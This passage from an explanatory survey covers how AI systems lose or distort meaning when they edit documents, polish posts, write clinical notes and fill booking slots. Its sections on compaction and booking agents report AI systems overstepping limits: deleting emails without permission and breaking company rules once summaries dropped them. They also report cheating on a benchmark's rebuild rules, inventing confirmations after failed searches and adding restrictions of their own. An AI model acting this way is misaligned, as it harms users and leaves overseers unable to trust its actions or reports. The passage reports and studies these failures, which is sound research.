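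*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the other studies. In it, models judged a chatbot's replies to people with mental health problems. GPT-4o mini caught 66.7% of the omissions but only 9.3% of the invented claims, with F1 scores of 0.59 and 0.17 respectively.

The task was quite different, however, because there was no source text and an omission meant missing advice, such as a crisis line left out of a reply to someone considering self-harm. A model can learn in training that such a reply should include one, so it has something specific to look for. Its training helps less when a reply recommends a drug with an invented but plausible name.

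The higher F1 is also due in large part to how often the model flagged omissions. Hussain and colleagues used equal numbers of good and faulty replies for this comparison, and only 53.8% of the model's omission warnings were right. It must therefore have flagged about 57% of the replies with no omission, not far below the 66.7% it flagged of those with one. GPT-5 also caught a larger share of omissions (71.8%) than of inventions (15.4%), but about three quarters of its omission warnings were wrong.

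## How much meaning do current systems lose when they edit, polish or record text?

Tests with planted errors show what a check can catch, but not how often systems make such errors on their own. To estimate that rate, researchers have to score real outputs, usually without a correct answer to compare them with. DELEGATE-52, the largest test of document editing, asks a model to make a change and then undo it, so that the result can be compared with the original document.

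### Twenty edits to the same file

Microsoft Research published the test in April 2026, in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. It has 310 sets of files covering 52 kinds of work, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. Each set has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), five to ten possible edits, and related files the model doesn't need.

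Every edit is paired with a second edit that reverses it. In one accounting task, the model splits a charity's ledger into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files into a single ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the merged ledger matches the original. Each step takes place in a fresh session, so the model can't recall the original. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 edits. A single edit may change a great deal, but a full round trip is a near-copy task with a known right answer.

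To score the result, the researchers wrote a parser for each kind of document. The recipe parser, for example, extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not. The table gives the average scores of six of the 19 models, where 100 means nothing was lost. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more.

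| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |

The three best models finished with an average score of about 75, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim that frontier models corrupt 25% of a document. The average loss across all 19 models was about half.

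The damage was very uneven. Failures of ten points or more accounted for at least 80% of the loss for every model, while other round trips were almost perfect. A user who checked the first few edits and found nothing wrong would have learned little about the next one. Early scores also predicted later ones poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten.

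The researchers separated missing content from altered content by counting items. If a recipe starts with 20 ingredients, comes back with 18 and scores 0.7, they attribute 0.1 of the 0.3 loss to deletion and 0.2 to corruption. Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss for two weak models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Losses from the better models are therefore harder to notice, because altering content doesn't make a file noticeably shorter.

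The contrast may be less sharp than in those figures. If a model drops one ingredient and invents another, the number of ingredients stays the same and the whole loss counts as corruption. When the researchers labelled individual failures instead, the share of deletions ranged only from 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 43% for GPT-4o.

In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 did worse on longer documents, finishing with a score of 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. It kept about 87% of the content when it repeated one edit and its inverse ten times, compared with 67% when the edits varied.

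Ordinary prose was harder than code or tables. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3 on scientific and engineering files and 89.9 on everyday documents. Python stood out among the 52 fields, with 17 of the 19 models preserving the files almost perfectly. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98, the researchers' standard for being ready for such work, in only 11 fields.

### Would a general-purpose score have found the damage?

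Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, so the researchers also tested whether simpler methods would have given the same results. They compared the parsers' scores for 9,851 model-reconstructed documents with scores from edit distance, ROUGE, embeddings and LLM judges. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked the documents in the same order as the parsers.

The best method, GPT-5.4 as a judge, reached a correlation of 0.63, but some documents were easy to score because the output was only a fragment of the original. On documents within 20% of the original length, the judge's correlation fell to 0.47, and several cheaper methods reached about 0.40. Overlap scores tended to penalise harmless changes of wording or format. Embeddings and LLM judges gave overly high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors, which is consistent with their weaknesses on negations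 and omissions.

This comparison assumes the parsers are right, so any disagreement counts against the other method. The researchers did test the parsers by removing known parts of a document and checking that the score fell in proportion. They acknowledge that a parser can still miss some aspects of meaning, especially in free prose.

### What the 25% figure can and cannot support

Few people ask an assistant to reorganise a file and then put it back, let alone ten times. The 25% figure therefore comes from a stress test, and the loss after one round trip, 3% to 6% for the three best models, is closer to what a single job might lose. A month after the paper appeared, Microsoft Research responded to the discussion about it in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), and described the aim as developing ways to evaluate long tasks, using a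 controlled method to examine how well information survives.

The artificial design doesn't necessarily exaggerate the losses. Philippe Laban, the paper's first author, explains in VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* that a model can't tell whether a given step is the change or its reversal. It therefore can't deliberately make an edit easy to undo, but it may do so by accident. GPT-5.4 classified 16.7% of 12,409 steps as carrying out only part of the instruction. A half-finished edit is usually easier to reverse, so some scores are probably too high. The test also can't show whether an error came from the change or its reversal.

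In the main experiment, the models had to write out every changed file in full. Four GPT models were also tested with tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all did worse, by an average of six points. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, criticized the tools, pointing out that they didn't include the usual command for replacing one passage and leaving the rest alone. The commenter also noted that reading and rewriting a whole file carries the same risk as writing it out without tools.

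That is a fair criticism of any claim that tools don't help, and the researchers describe their set as basic. But the models could have written a short program to replace a passage, and GPT-5.4 used code for 45% of its edits without beating its own score from the main experiment. A replace command would also be of limited use for splitting and merging files, which were among the hardest tasks. It should help much more with small corrections, where most of the text should stay unchanged.

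The models are also getting old. The score rose from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5 for the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4. With progress that fast, the 25% figure probably overstates what the best models lose now.

### When the instruction is only to correct the grammar

Grammar correction is a clearer case of near-copying, since the model has no reason to move or restructure anything. Abdulhai and colleagues, who found the self-driving car essay whose reasoning a model reversed, tested grammar correction on 86 student essays written in 2021. They asked three small models to "Revise this essay for grammar," and in some runs they also gave the model an expert's comments on the draft.

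To measure the change in meaning, they turned each draft and revision into an embedding. They then reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which a set of points varies most. The further an essay's revision was from its draft, the more they took its meaning to have changed.

In one embedding model, grammar edits made without expert comments shifted the essays by 0.010 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. With the comments, the shifts rose to 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The paper's statement that grammar edits significantly alter meaning refers to the runs with comments. Those comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that followed them had to do more than correct the grammar.

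The paper also reports large shifts from "minimal" edits, but the prompt for those edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." Much of the evidence on minimal editing therefore comes from models that were told to rewrite. With a second embedding model, these rewrites moved the essays by 0.24 to 0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, compared with about 0.04 to 0.05 for their grammar edits.

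Embedding distances are hard to interpret. An embedding can change very little when an edit reverses a sentence's meaning, as earlier tests with negated sentences showed, and it may change a lot when an edit makes the tone more formal. Reducing embeddings to two dimensions discards more information.

The comparison with human editing also does not suit the grammar task, because the students revised their essays in response to the expert's comments rather than just copy-editing them. A better baseline would be the same drafts corrected by a professional who changed nothing else.

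The self-driving car essay shows that a grammar correction can reverse a reason, but the map can't measure how often that happens. One grammar edit per essay from each of the three models makes only 258 texts, so people could have read them all and counted how many changed a claim.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took neither side was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on a chatbot than among those who had no access to one. This result concerns essays that a model largely wrote, not drafts that it polished. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write the essay.

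### Posts that drift towards one side

Polishing can leave every fact in place and still change how strongly a text takes a side. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, looked for such changes in short texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and atheism. They asked nine models either to improve an existing post or to draft one from a one-sentence argument, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning.

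The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). For every topic they built five classifiers, each using a different embedding model, to compare a text with the average of human posts on each side. The drift is the polished post's score minus the original's. For instance, a post that went from 0.60 to 0.68 would have drifted by 0.08 towards "in favour".

Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, shifted the stance of posts on every topic in the main set, moving them towards "in favour" on all except atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though a few combinations of model and topic had no clear shift. The opinions that models gave when asked directly were only a rough guide to these shifts, with a correlation of 0.41. The models spoke favourably of atheism, for example, but tended to weaken posts that supported it.

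The press release *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) says that the models "consistently changed the direction of social media posts". The finding is an average drift in strength of opinion, though readers could take it to mean that posts for gun control became posts against it. The main analysis can't show such reversals because it leaves out every polished post that the classifiers placed on the opposite side from the original. The researchers assumed that few users would publish such a post. Including these posts gave a similar average drift.

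The classifiers' score measures their confidence that a post is in favour, not the strength of its stance, so a clearer supportive post may score higher without being more extreme. But clarity alone should raise supporters' scores and lower opponents' scores, so it doesn't easily explain a drift in one direction. Politeness might explain it, because an angry post may look less opposed after a model removes the insults, even though its claims are the same.

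One check suggests the scores do respond to opinion. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added a political viewpoint to the models' instructions, the drift changed as expected. For example, the drift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative.

A small drift could matter if the same software edits many people's posts. To explore this, the researchers adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. At each step, a person's new opinion mixes their original opinion, x₀, with the average of what they read from others after the AI has edited it:

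new opinion = λ × x₀ + (1 − λ) × average of f(x)

f(x) = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

Here x is another person's actual opinion and f(x) is how it reads after editing. λ is a person's stubbornness, ν is the opinion the AI pulls every post towards, and a smaller m means a stronger pull. Suppose everyone starts at 0.50, with λ = 0.2, m = 0.95 and ν = 0.70. The first edit moves a post only from 0.50 to 0.51. But people then adjust to what they read and write new posts, which the AI edits again, and opinions eventually settle at about 0.53, a shift more than three times as large as the first.

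These numbers are made up, and the simple version of the model assumes that the AI edits everything people read. The researchers also ran simulations on real social networks, using drifts estimated from their experiments, and again found that the network could amplify the bias. How far this happens in practice depends on whether people accept the edits. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts, which it discontinued shortly after the researchers submitted their paper.

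A product's instructions to its model can introduce their own bias. The researchers recreated the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which the model Grok adds context to a post. On abortion, the context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones. By removing X's instructions one at a time, they traced the difference to an instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". Adding context differs from polishing, but the result suggests that a product's behaviour should not be attributed to the model alone.

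### Clinical notes from three commercial scribes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), the companion audit to the same team's study of LLM judges, tested three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were British recordings of real clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were American encounters, and the researchers had written the other 40. The scribes produced 565 notes, because one of them supplied two versions of each.

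The audit found errors in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors.
2. The researchers kept the 5,898 that the model had rated as sufficiently important.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately compared each alleged error with the transcript and the full note, under instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so. GPT-5.4 decided the cases on which they disagreed.

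After the third step, 618 findings remained. Many were duplicates, and the researchers estimate that the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors. At least one finding remained in 177 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

Several of the errors could affect treatment. A clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. Another note replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. An electrocardiogram was recorded as done when reception still had to arrange it. Two products recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place, because they followed telephone calls.

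One clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, but the note recorded that the splint had been applied. A check that only looked for the note's words in the transcript would miss this error, because the transcript mentions the splint. Catching it would also require detecting that the clinician had withdrawn the proposal.

The test conditions probably caused some of the errors. The products had no patient records, and when a name was inaudible they sometimes invented one. One patient became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In a clinic, the software might have taken the name from the patient's file. Without invented identities and dates, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%.

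A physician who co-wrote the paper reviewed a sample of the findings and upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a different sample. But the researchers had mixed in 13 alleged errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of those genuine too. We can't tell from these samples whether the models were too strict or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error.

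To find out how much the review standard mattered, Fox and colleagues reviewed 1,295 of the alleged errors, from 115 notes, in four ways. The strict instruction was the same as in the audit. The lenient one was for the model to uphold any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even a minor or arguable one.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Alleged errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
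|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes and the alleged errors were identical in every row. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 almost doubled the share of notes counted as faulty, and changing the instruction caused nearly every note to be counted as faulty. Fox and colleagues therefore argue that a failure rate means little without the method that produced it, and they don't treat either extreme as the true rate. I read 31.3% as a low estimate of the share of notes that a careful clinician would want to correct, since both clinicians also accepted as real some errors that the strict reviewers had rejected.

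The standard also affects which errors seem most common. Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in several audits by human reviewers. The strict reviewers upheld 32.2% of alleged errors in doses and measurements but only 6.1% of alleged omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the reviewers had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

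Some of the disagreement disappears when researchers count affected notes instead of individual errors. Omissions affected 15.4% of the notes in this audit, and physicians in an earlier pilot reported accidental omissions in 18% of the AI drafts they had reviewed.

### An arrest warrant becomes an arrest

Apple's notification summaries condense several alerts from an app into a line or two on a phone's lock screen. In November 2024, a summary of New York Times alerts reported that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested. The International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest, but the summary left out the warrant.

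The following month, the BBC complained to Apple that a summary of BBC alerts falsely said a murder suspect had shot himself. The summaries appeared under the news organisations' names, so readers could easily blame the organisations for the mistake. In January 2025 Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps. It brought the feature back later that year with iOS 26, as an option with a warning that summaries might change a headline's meaning.

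These cases show that a short, fluent summary can reach the public with a serious error, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them. People post screenshots of the errors they notice, while correct summaries and unnoticed errors leave no public trace. Apple's decision to suspend the feature is better evidence that the errors were serious than that they were common.

### Why these rates do not fit on one scale

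The 25% from document editing and the 31.3% from clinical notes can't be used to rank these systems, because the first is a share of content and the second is a share of notes. As with slot accuracy, one doesn't determine the other. If 100 messages have ten details each, losing 3% of the details could affect anywhere from three to 30 messages.

Results within DELEGATE-52 also depend on whether the measure is average loss or the share of runs with a large failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 19% of the content on average, and 38% of its runs had a large failure. Neither number can be worked out from the other without knowing how the losses were distributed.

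The figures can also rise or fall without any change in the system under test:

| Evidence | What the figure measures | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Document editing | Average share of weighted content lost after 20 edits | The length of the files and the number and variety of edits |
| Grammar correction | Distance moved on a map of embeddings | The embedding model and the essays used to draw the map |
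| Polished posts | Average change in a classifier's score | The topics and the human posts that define each side |
| Clinical notes | Share of notes with at least one upheld error | The reviewing model, its instructions and the mix of consultations |

The rate in the last row depends heavily on the mix of consultations. The same scribes had an upheld error in 43.4% of notes from the British recordings but in 13.5% of notes from one group of scripted consultations. A clinic with different patients could get a different rate from the same product, even with the same reviewers.

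The studies also differ in whether they include a human baseline. The scribe audit and DELEGATE-52 have none. Fox and colleagues do cite a vendor's comparison for the scribe audit, in which 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes contained invented content. If those figures are right, replacing physicians' notes with AI notes would raise the share with invented content by only 11 percentage points. For DELEGATE-52, an accountant who split and merged a ledger ten times by hand would presumably make some mistakes too, but nobody knows whether 1% or 10% of the content would be lost.

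## What does a lost detail do to the task?

Many assistants also act on the text they process. They search databases, make bookings and delete files, so a lost detail can cause a wrong action before anyone reads the text.

### From the request to the confirmation

Suppose the traveller sends the hotel request to an automated booking assistant instead of a clerk. The traveller has two stays in Leeds, on 7 March and 14 March, with two rooms for each stay. The table compares what happens when the assistant stores the date and when it doesn't.

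| Step | Date stored | Date lost |
|---|---|---|
| Slots | cancel, 2 rooms, Leeds, 14 March | cancel, 2 rooms, Leeds |
| Database search | Two-room bookings in Leeds on 14 March | Two-room bookings in Leeds |
| Result | One booking | Two bookings, 7 March first |
| Action | Cancels 14 March | Cancels 7 March |
| Reply | "Your two rooms in Leeds are cancelled." | "Your two rooms in Leeds are cancelled." |

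The reply is true in both cases. The traveller will probably discover the mistake at the hotel desk on 7 March. A cautious assistant would ask which booking to cancel, but only if its designers had designed it to ask when it finds two results.

An empty slot broadens the search, so the results include everything the correct search would have found, and often more. A wrong value is more likely to produce no results, as a search for ten rooms in Leeds would. The software can at least treat an empty result as a sign that the request may be wrong.

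Kulhánek, Hudeček and colleagues (2021), in *AuGPT*, describe a system with this structure. It runs GPT-2, an early language model, twice for each message from the user. On the first run, the model reads the conversation and writes down the slots. The software then searches the database, and on the second run the model writes a reply. In slightly simplified notation:

p(r | c) = Σ p(r | Query(b), b, c) × p(b | c)

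Here c is the conversation, r is the reply, b is one possible set of slots, and the sum covers all such sets. The search, Query(b), depends only on the slots, so a date missing from b never reaches the database, even though it is still in the conversation.

In one test, a user booked a train for one person and then asked for a table at a restaurant. The system copied the "1" from the train booking without asking how many people would be eating, then reported that the restaurant booking was successful and gave a reference number.

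A fluent reply is poor evidence that the slots are right. AuGPT filled 97.2% of individual slots correctly, but the whole set was correct only 54% to 57% of the time. Giving the model the correct slots before it replied did not improve its BLEU scores, but the replies had placeholders instead of names and numbers, so BLEU measured only the wording around them.

Mistakes can also carry over into later turns of a dialogue. *Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples* (2025) reports that when language models fill slots, these carried-over errors are much more frequent than new ones. Missed values, especially names, affected later turns the most.

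### Early evidence from voice assistants

Some of the early evidence comes from users who had to repeat a request to an assistant. Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017), in *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*, took 1,000 pairs of similar consecutive requests from the logs of a commercial Japanese assistant. One of the assistant's developers identified why each user had tried again. Among the cases where the assistant had made an error, 57.2% were due to speech recognition and 31.2% to language understanding, which includes slot filling.

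These figures leave out people who didn't try again. Unsupported actions made up 1.4% of the errors, compared with 14% in another researcher's count that was not limited to repeated requests. Sano and colleagues conclude that users tend to give up when told that an action is unsupported. Users who receive a plausible but wrong result may not repeat the request either, so silent errors are probably undercounted too.

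*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes software Amazon used to repair failed Alexa requests. The software searched three months of anonymised logs for users' rewordings that had worked. It learned, for example, to replace "play maj and dragons" with "play imagine dragons". It made such changes without asking, because a confirmation question would annoy users. In a live comparison with unaltered requests, rewriting cut the rate of defective interactions by more than 30%.

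The same software could also introduce errors. It changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne", possibly because users whose first request had failed often settled for something similar. When learning from the logs, it treated a session as successful unless there was a sign of failure, such as the user saying "stop", so playing the wrong album counted as a success if nobody interrupted it.

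The 2021 study of AuGPT linked wrong slots to failed tasks more directly. Experts held 130 conversations with the system and found 61 errors in 50 of them, but only 17 conversations failed. They attributed 30 errors and ten failures to wrong slots, and 21 errors but only two failures to poor choices about what to say next. Kulhánek and colleagues did not rerun the failed conversations with corrected slots, so the link depends on the experts' judgement of the cause.

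### Wrong values in current voice agents

*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tests only whether a voice agent can get one value exactly right. The agent asks a simulated caller for a missing detail, such as a name, date or email address, and enters it in a database. The caller cooperates fully and spells things accurately on request. Each task has three versions, with ordinary sound, heavy noise or interruptions. Four voice configurations stored the right value in all three versions for only 14% to 41% of the tasks.

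A text-based agent passed all 200 tasks. This comparison is stronger evidence than a correlation because the voice agents had the same tasks, and the agents clearly could do them in writing. The voice agents failed at hearing the value or correcting it. Reading a value back often didn't help. In three of the configurations, only 24% to 37% of the wrong values that the agents checked ended up right. The agents often repeated the error or invented a replacement.

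When a task needs several values, one wrong value makes the whole record wrong. In calls with three fields, 75% of the fields were right but only 53% of the calls succeeded. If errors were independent, about 42% of the calls would have succeeded (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), so the errors must have clustered in certain calls. When the software validated each field and let the agent retry, success on calls with several fields rose from 64% to 82%. Ray and Barres can't tell how much of the gain came from validating and how much from retrying.

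Other evidence is only correlational. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found that most models succeeded less often when they made more errors in calling software tools, but harder tasks may cause both the errors and the failures. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that one wrong character makes a confirmation code unusable, so it is plausible that errors also cause failures directly.

In some tasks, other problems cause more failures than lost values do. *OptionWorld* (2026) sorts the failures of six long-term personal assistants by cause. Errors in storing or updating the state of a task caused only 6.4% of them. The largest group, 30.2%, came from information that the assistant had never obtained or put together in time. Another 18.9% came from restrictions that the assistant had added itself, for example by treating a ban on commitments as a ban on enquiries. An added restriction also changes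 the meaning of an instruction, but a check for missing details would not find it.

### Asking for one kind of car and searching for another

An assistant can understand a request and still lose a detail when it converts the user's words into terms a database accepts. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues studied this problem in September 2026 using live commercial services and twelve language models.

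The documentation for one car-listing service described the vehicle condition field as "used or new", although the service also accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned cars. These are used cars that have passed an inspection and usually come with a warranty. When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 cases. The service returned 21 plausible listings for the wrong cars, with no error message.

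Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade, because the model weakens the request to what the documented terms can express. Every certified pre-owned car is a used car, so the original request entails the weaker one, just as the full hotel request entails the version without its date. The query is valid and the results match it, so a program can detect the problem only by comparing the query with what the user asked for.

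Another service, a directory of people and companies, failed silently in two other ways, reporting success each time. A search for "vp" at companies of a certain size found 28,417 people, but the same search with "vice_president" found none. When the size range was written with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored the range and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size limit.

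The best causal evidence comes from a change to a tool's description. For one field, the published description gave only one example of a permitted value, and all 88 searches failed silently. When Li and colleagues listed every permitted value in machine-readable form and changed nothing else, none of 89 searches failed. In tests on two other services, which included the car searches, the same change reduced failures from 23 of 179 to 0 of 176.

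Li and colleagues also recorded the models' replies in 94 conversations that ended with an empty result. The models tried another value in only 11 of these and never found the right one. In 41% of the conversations the reply was that nothing matched, and in 12% it contained a made-up figure. When the search terms were valid, the models did not report existing data as missing. A list of the wrong cars gives even less sign of an error than an empty result does.

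The tests of the models covered only three services. Li and colleagues are also affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to access those services, although their results reflect poorly on the services it offers.

*When the Database Fails* (2026) reports similar behaviour in booking assistants. It tested six models by returning empty results, results of the wrong kind, or server errors, and found that they could respond by inventing venues and confirmations. More careful instructions helped, but 6% to 37% of responses still contained inventions, depending on the model.

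Outright false confirmations may be rarer in ordinary use. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) conservatively reviewed 1,290 failed checks on voice agents and found at least 27 in which the agent announced an action that its own records contradicted. The benchmark also includes a case much like "confirm and then cancel", in which an agent had to offer to freeze a lost bank card before replacing it. When the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze, agents followed the procedure in only one of 33 calls, though the conversations stayed fluent.

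### Which instructions disappear from a summary?

Context compaction changes far more wording than a near-copy task, because a short summary replaces most of the conversation. The summary usually keeps the goal, the progress so far and the next steps, so it seems complete even if it leaves out a rule the user set at the start.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an email assistant, after a Meta researcher reported that a similar assistant had deleted her emails. In the test, the user asked for suggestions about what to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". When the conversation reached 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything.

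In 100 sessions, the assistant deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The assistant deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left the instruction out (37%).

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different instructions into long conversations and then compacted them. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. Several factors affected the rate:

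- **Type:** Instructions about how to carry out a task survived least often. Preferences between equally good answers did better, but even the best result for any type was 36%.
- **Position:** Most of the language models that wrote summaries kept an instruction more often when it came late in the conversation.
- **Wording:** Calling an instruction important and stating that it applied to the whole session raised one model's rate from 9.1% to 24.1% on one set of conversations.
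- **Length:** On the same set, the rate reached about 90% when the conversation was only 10,000 tokens long.

The results for real coding sessions are much better. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 269 instructions from 44 sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of them. Wang and colleagues' results were likely worse because they used mostly small or open-weight models and added instructions that often had little to do with the surrounding conversation. The real instructions were also likely easier to keep because many described the program the user wanted, which is information needed to continue the work.

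In the real sessions, how often an instruction was lost also depended on its type. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An overall figure of 81% could therefore reassure a user whose most important instruction was "don't touch the customer database", even though summaries dropped that type most often.

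### Does losing the rule cause the violation?

The difference between 37% and 8% in the email test is only a correlation, because summaries that kept the instruction may have differed in other ways. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Chen gave seven models rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something the rules forbade. No model broke a rule while the rule was still in the conversation. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs.

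Chen then compared runs by whether the rule had survived. The violation rate was 0% in the 90 runs that kept the rule and 38% in the 315 that lost it. In some of these runs, Chen had tried to make the summary lose the rule, so they don't show how often a rule disappears in ordinary use. The comparison also shows only a correlation, though a striking one.

To test whether the missing rules caused the failures, Chen put them back into the summaries and changed nothing else. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 60% of runs when the summary left them out and in none when it included them. It also never broke them in a long conversation that had not been compacted, so length alone did not explain the failures. The experiment covered only one model.

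Rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Testing only the acting model would therefore miss much of the risk.

Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms by only six. Even without an instruction, a model may refuse to disclose a customer's social security number, but it can't infer that a company requires approval for purchases above $100. The traveller's date is like the company rule, because a model's training could supply neither.

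Restoring a lost instruction does not always fix the problem. When Wang and colleagues repeated the user's instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. The summaries and inboxes were the same, so the reminder caused the improvement. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. In one session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional emails and spam.

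### Benchmark scores can stay the same while rules disappear

In October 2026, Salle and colleagues tested compaction on three benchmarks that take AI agents hours to complete. They set the software to compact the conversation at different lengths, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Earlier compaction meant more summaries and more chances to lose something, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did worse with the earliest compaction on one benchmark, scoring 0.38 compared with about 0.60 with later compaction.

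One of the benchmarks asks an agent to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: it must not copy the original, use the internet, or submit work derived from the original. On average, the first summary had already lost about one of the three rules, and the tenth had lost about two, even though the models were explicitly instructed to keep constraints. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted an average of 0.51 rules, while GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted 2.73.

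Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to where the information is stored. The agent's files remain on disk, so it can reread its own work after compaction. The rules exist only in the conversation, so once a summary drops them, later summaries cannot recover them. The score depends on whether the finished program works, so the agent can forget the rules for building it without lowering the score.

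In the runs where agents broke the rules, the cheating began before the first compaction, so these results don't show that losing the rules made agents cheat. Cheating could even have caused the loss, since an agent that is already cheating may be less likely to repeat the rules in its summary.

### Storing instructions outside the summary

Software can store instructions separately in case a summary loses them. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction into a list. After compaction, the software added this list to the end of the summary. The list contained 90.3% to 95.1% of the instructions, depending on the type of conversation.

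They tested whether models followed an instruction by offering two possible actions, only one of which complied with it. With the summary alone, models chose correctly about 54% of the time, close to guessing. With the list, they chose correctly 93.4% to 96.3% of the time. Asking for a summary that kept instructions worked less well. In ordinary chats, such summaries kept fewer than 40% of them.

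Chen tested a similar method, which stores the exact wording of a rule and adds it back after every compaction. This reduced violations from 30% to 0% across the seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It also did not make the models refuse too much. In a separate test, three models completed 99% of permitted actions with the stored rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in the original conversation.

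Both methods need an instruction that software can recognise and copy, so they would suit "do not delete anything until I confirm" better than a preference that the user only hinted at. The software must also detect when an instruction no longer applies. If the user of the email assistant later writes "go ahead and delete them", a stored ban would block an action the user has now approved.

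## Do users notice, and what happens to their trust?

If software misses a lost detail, only the people involved can still catch it. This is hard when an AI relays a message between them. A traveller who sends a hotel request this way knows the date but may never see the text the hotel receives, while the clerk sees that text but not the original request. A writer who has AI polish a draft can at least compare the two versions, and a doctor who signs an AI-written note can check it against memory.

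### Failures that draw no reaction

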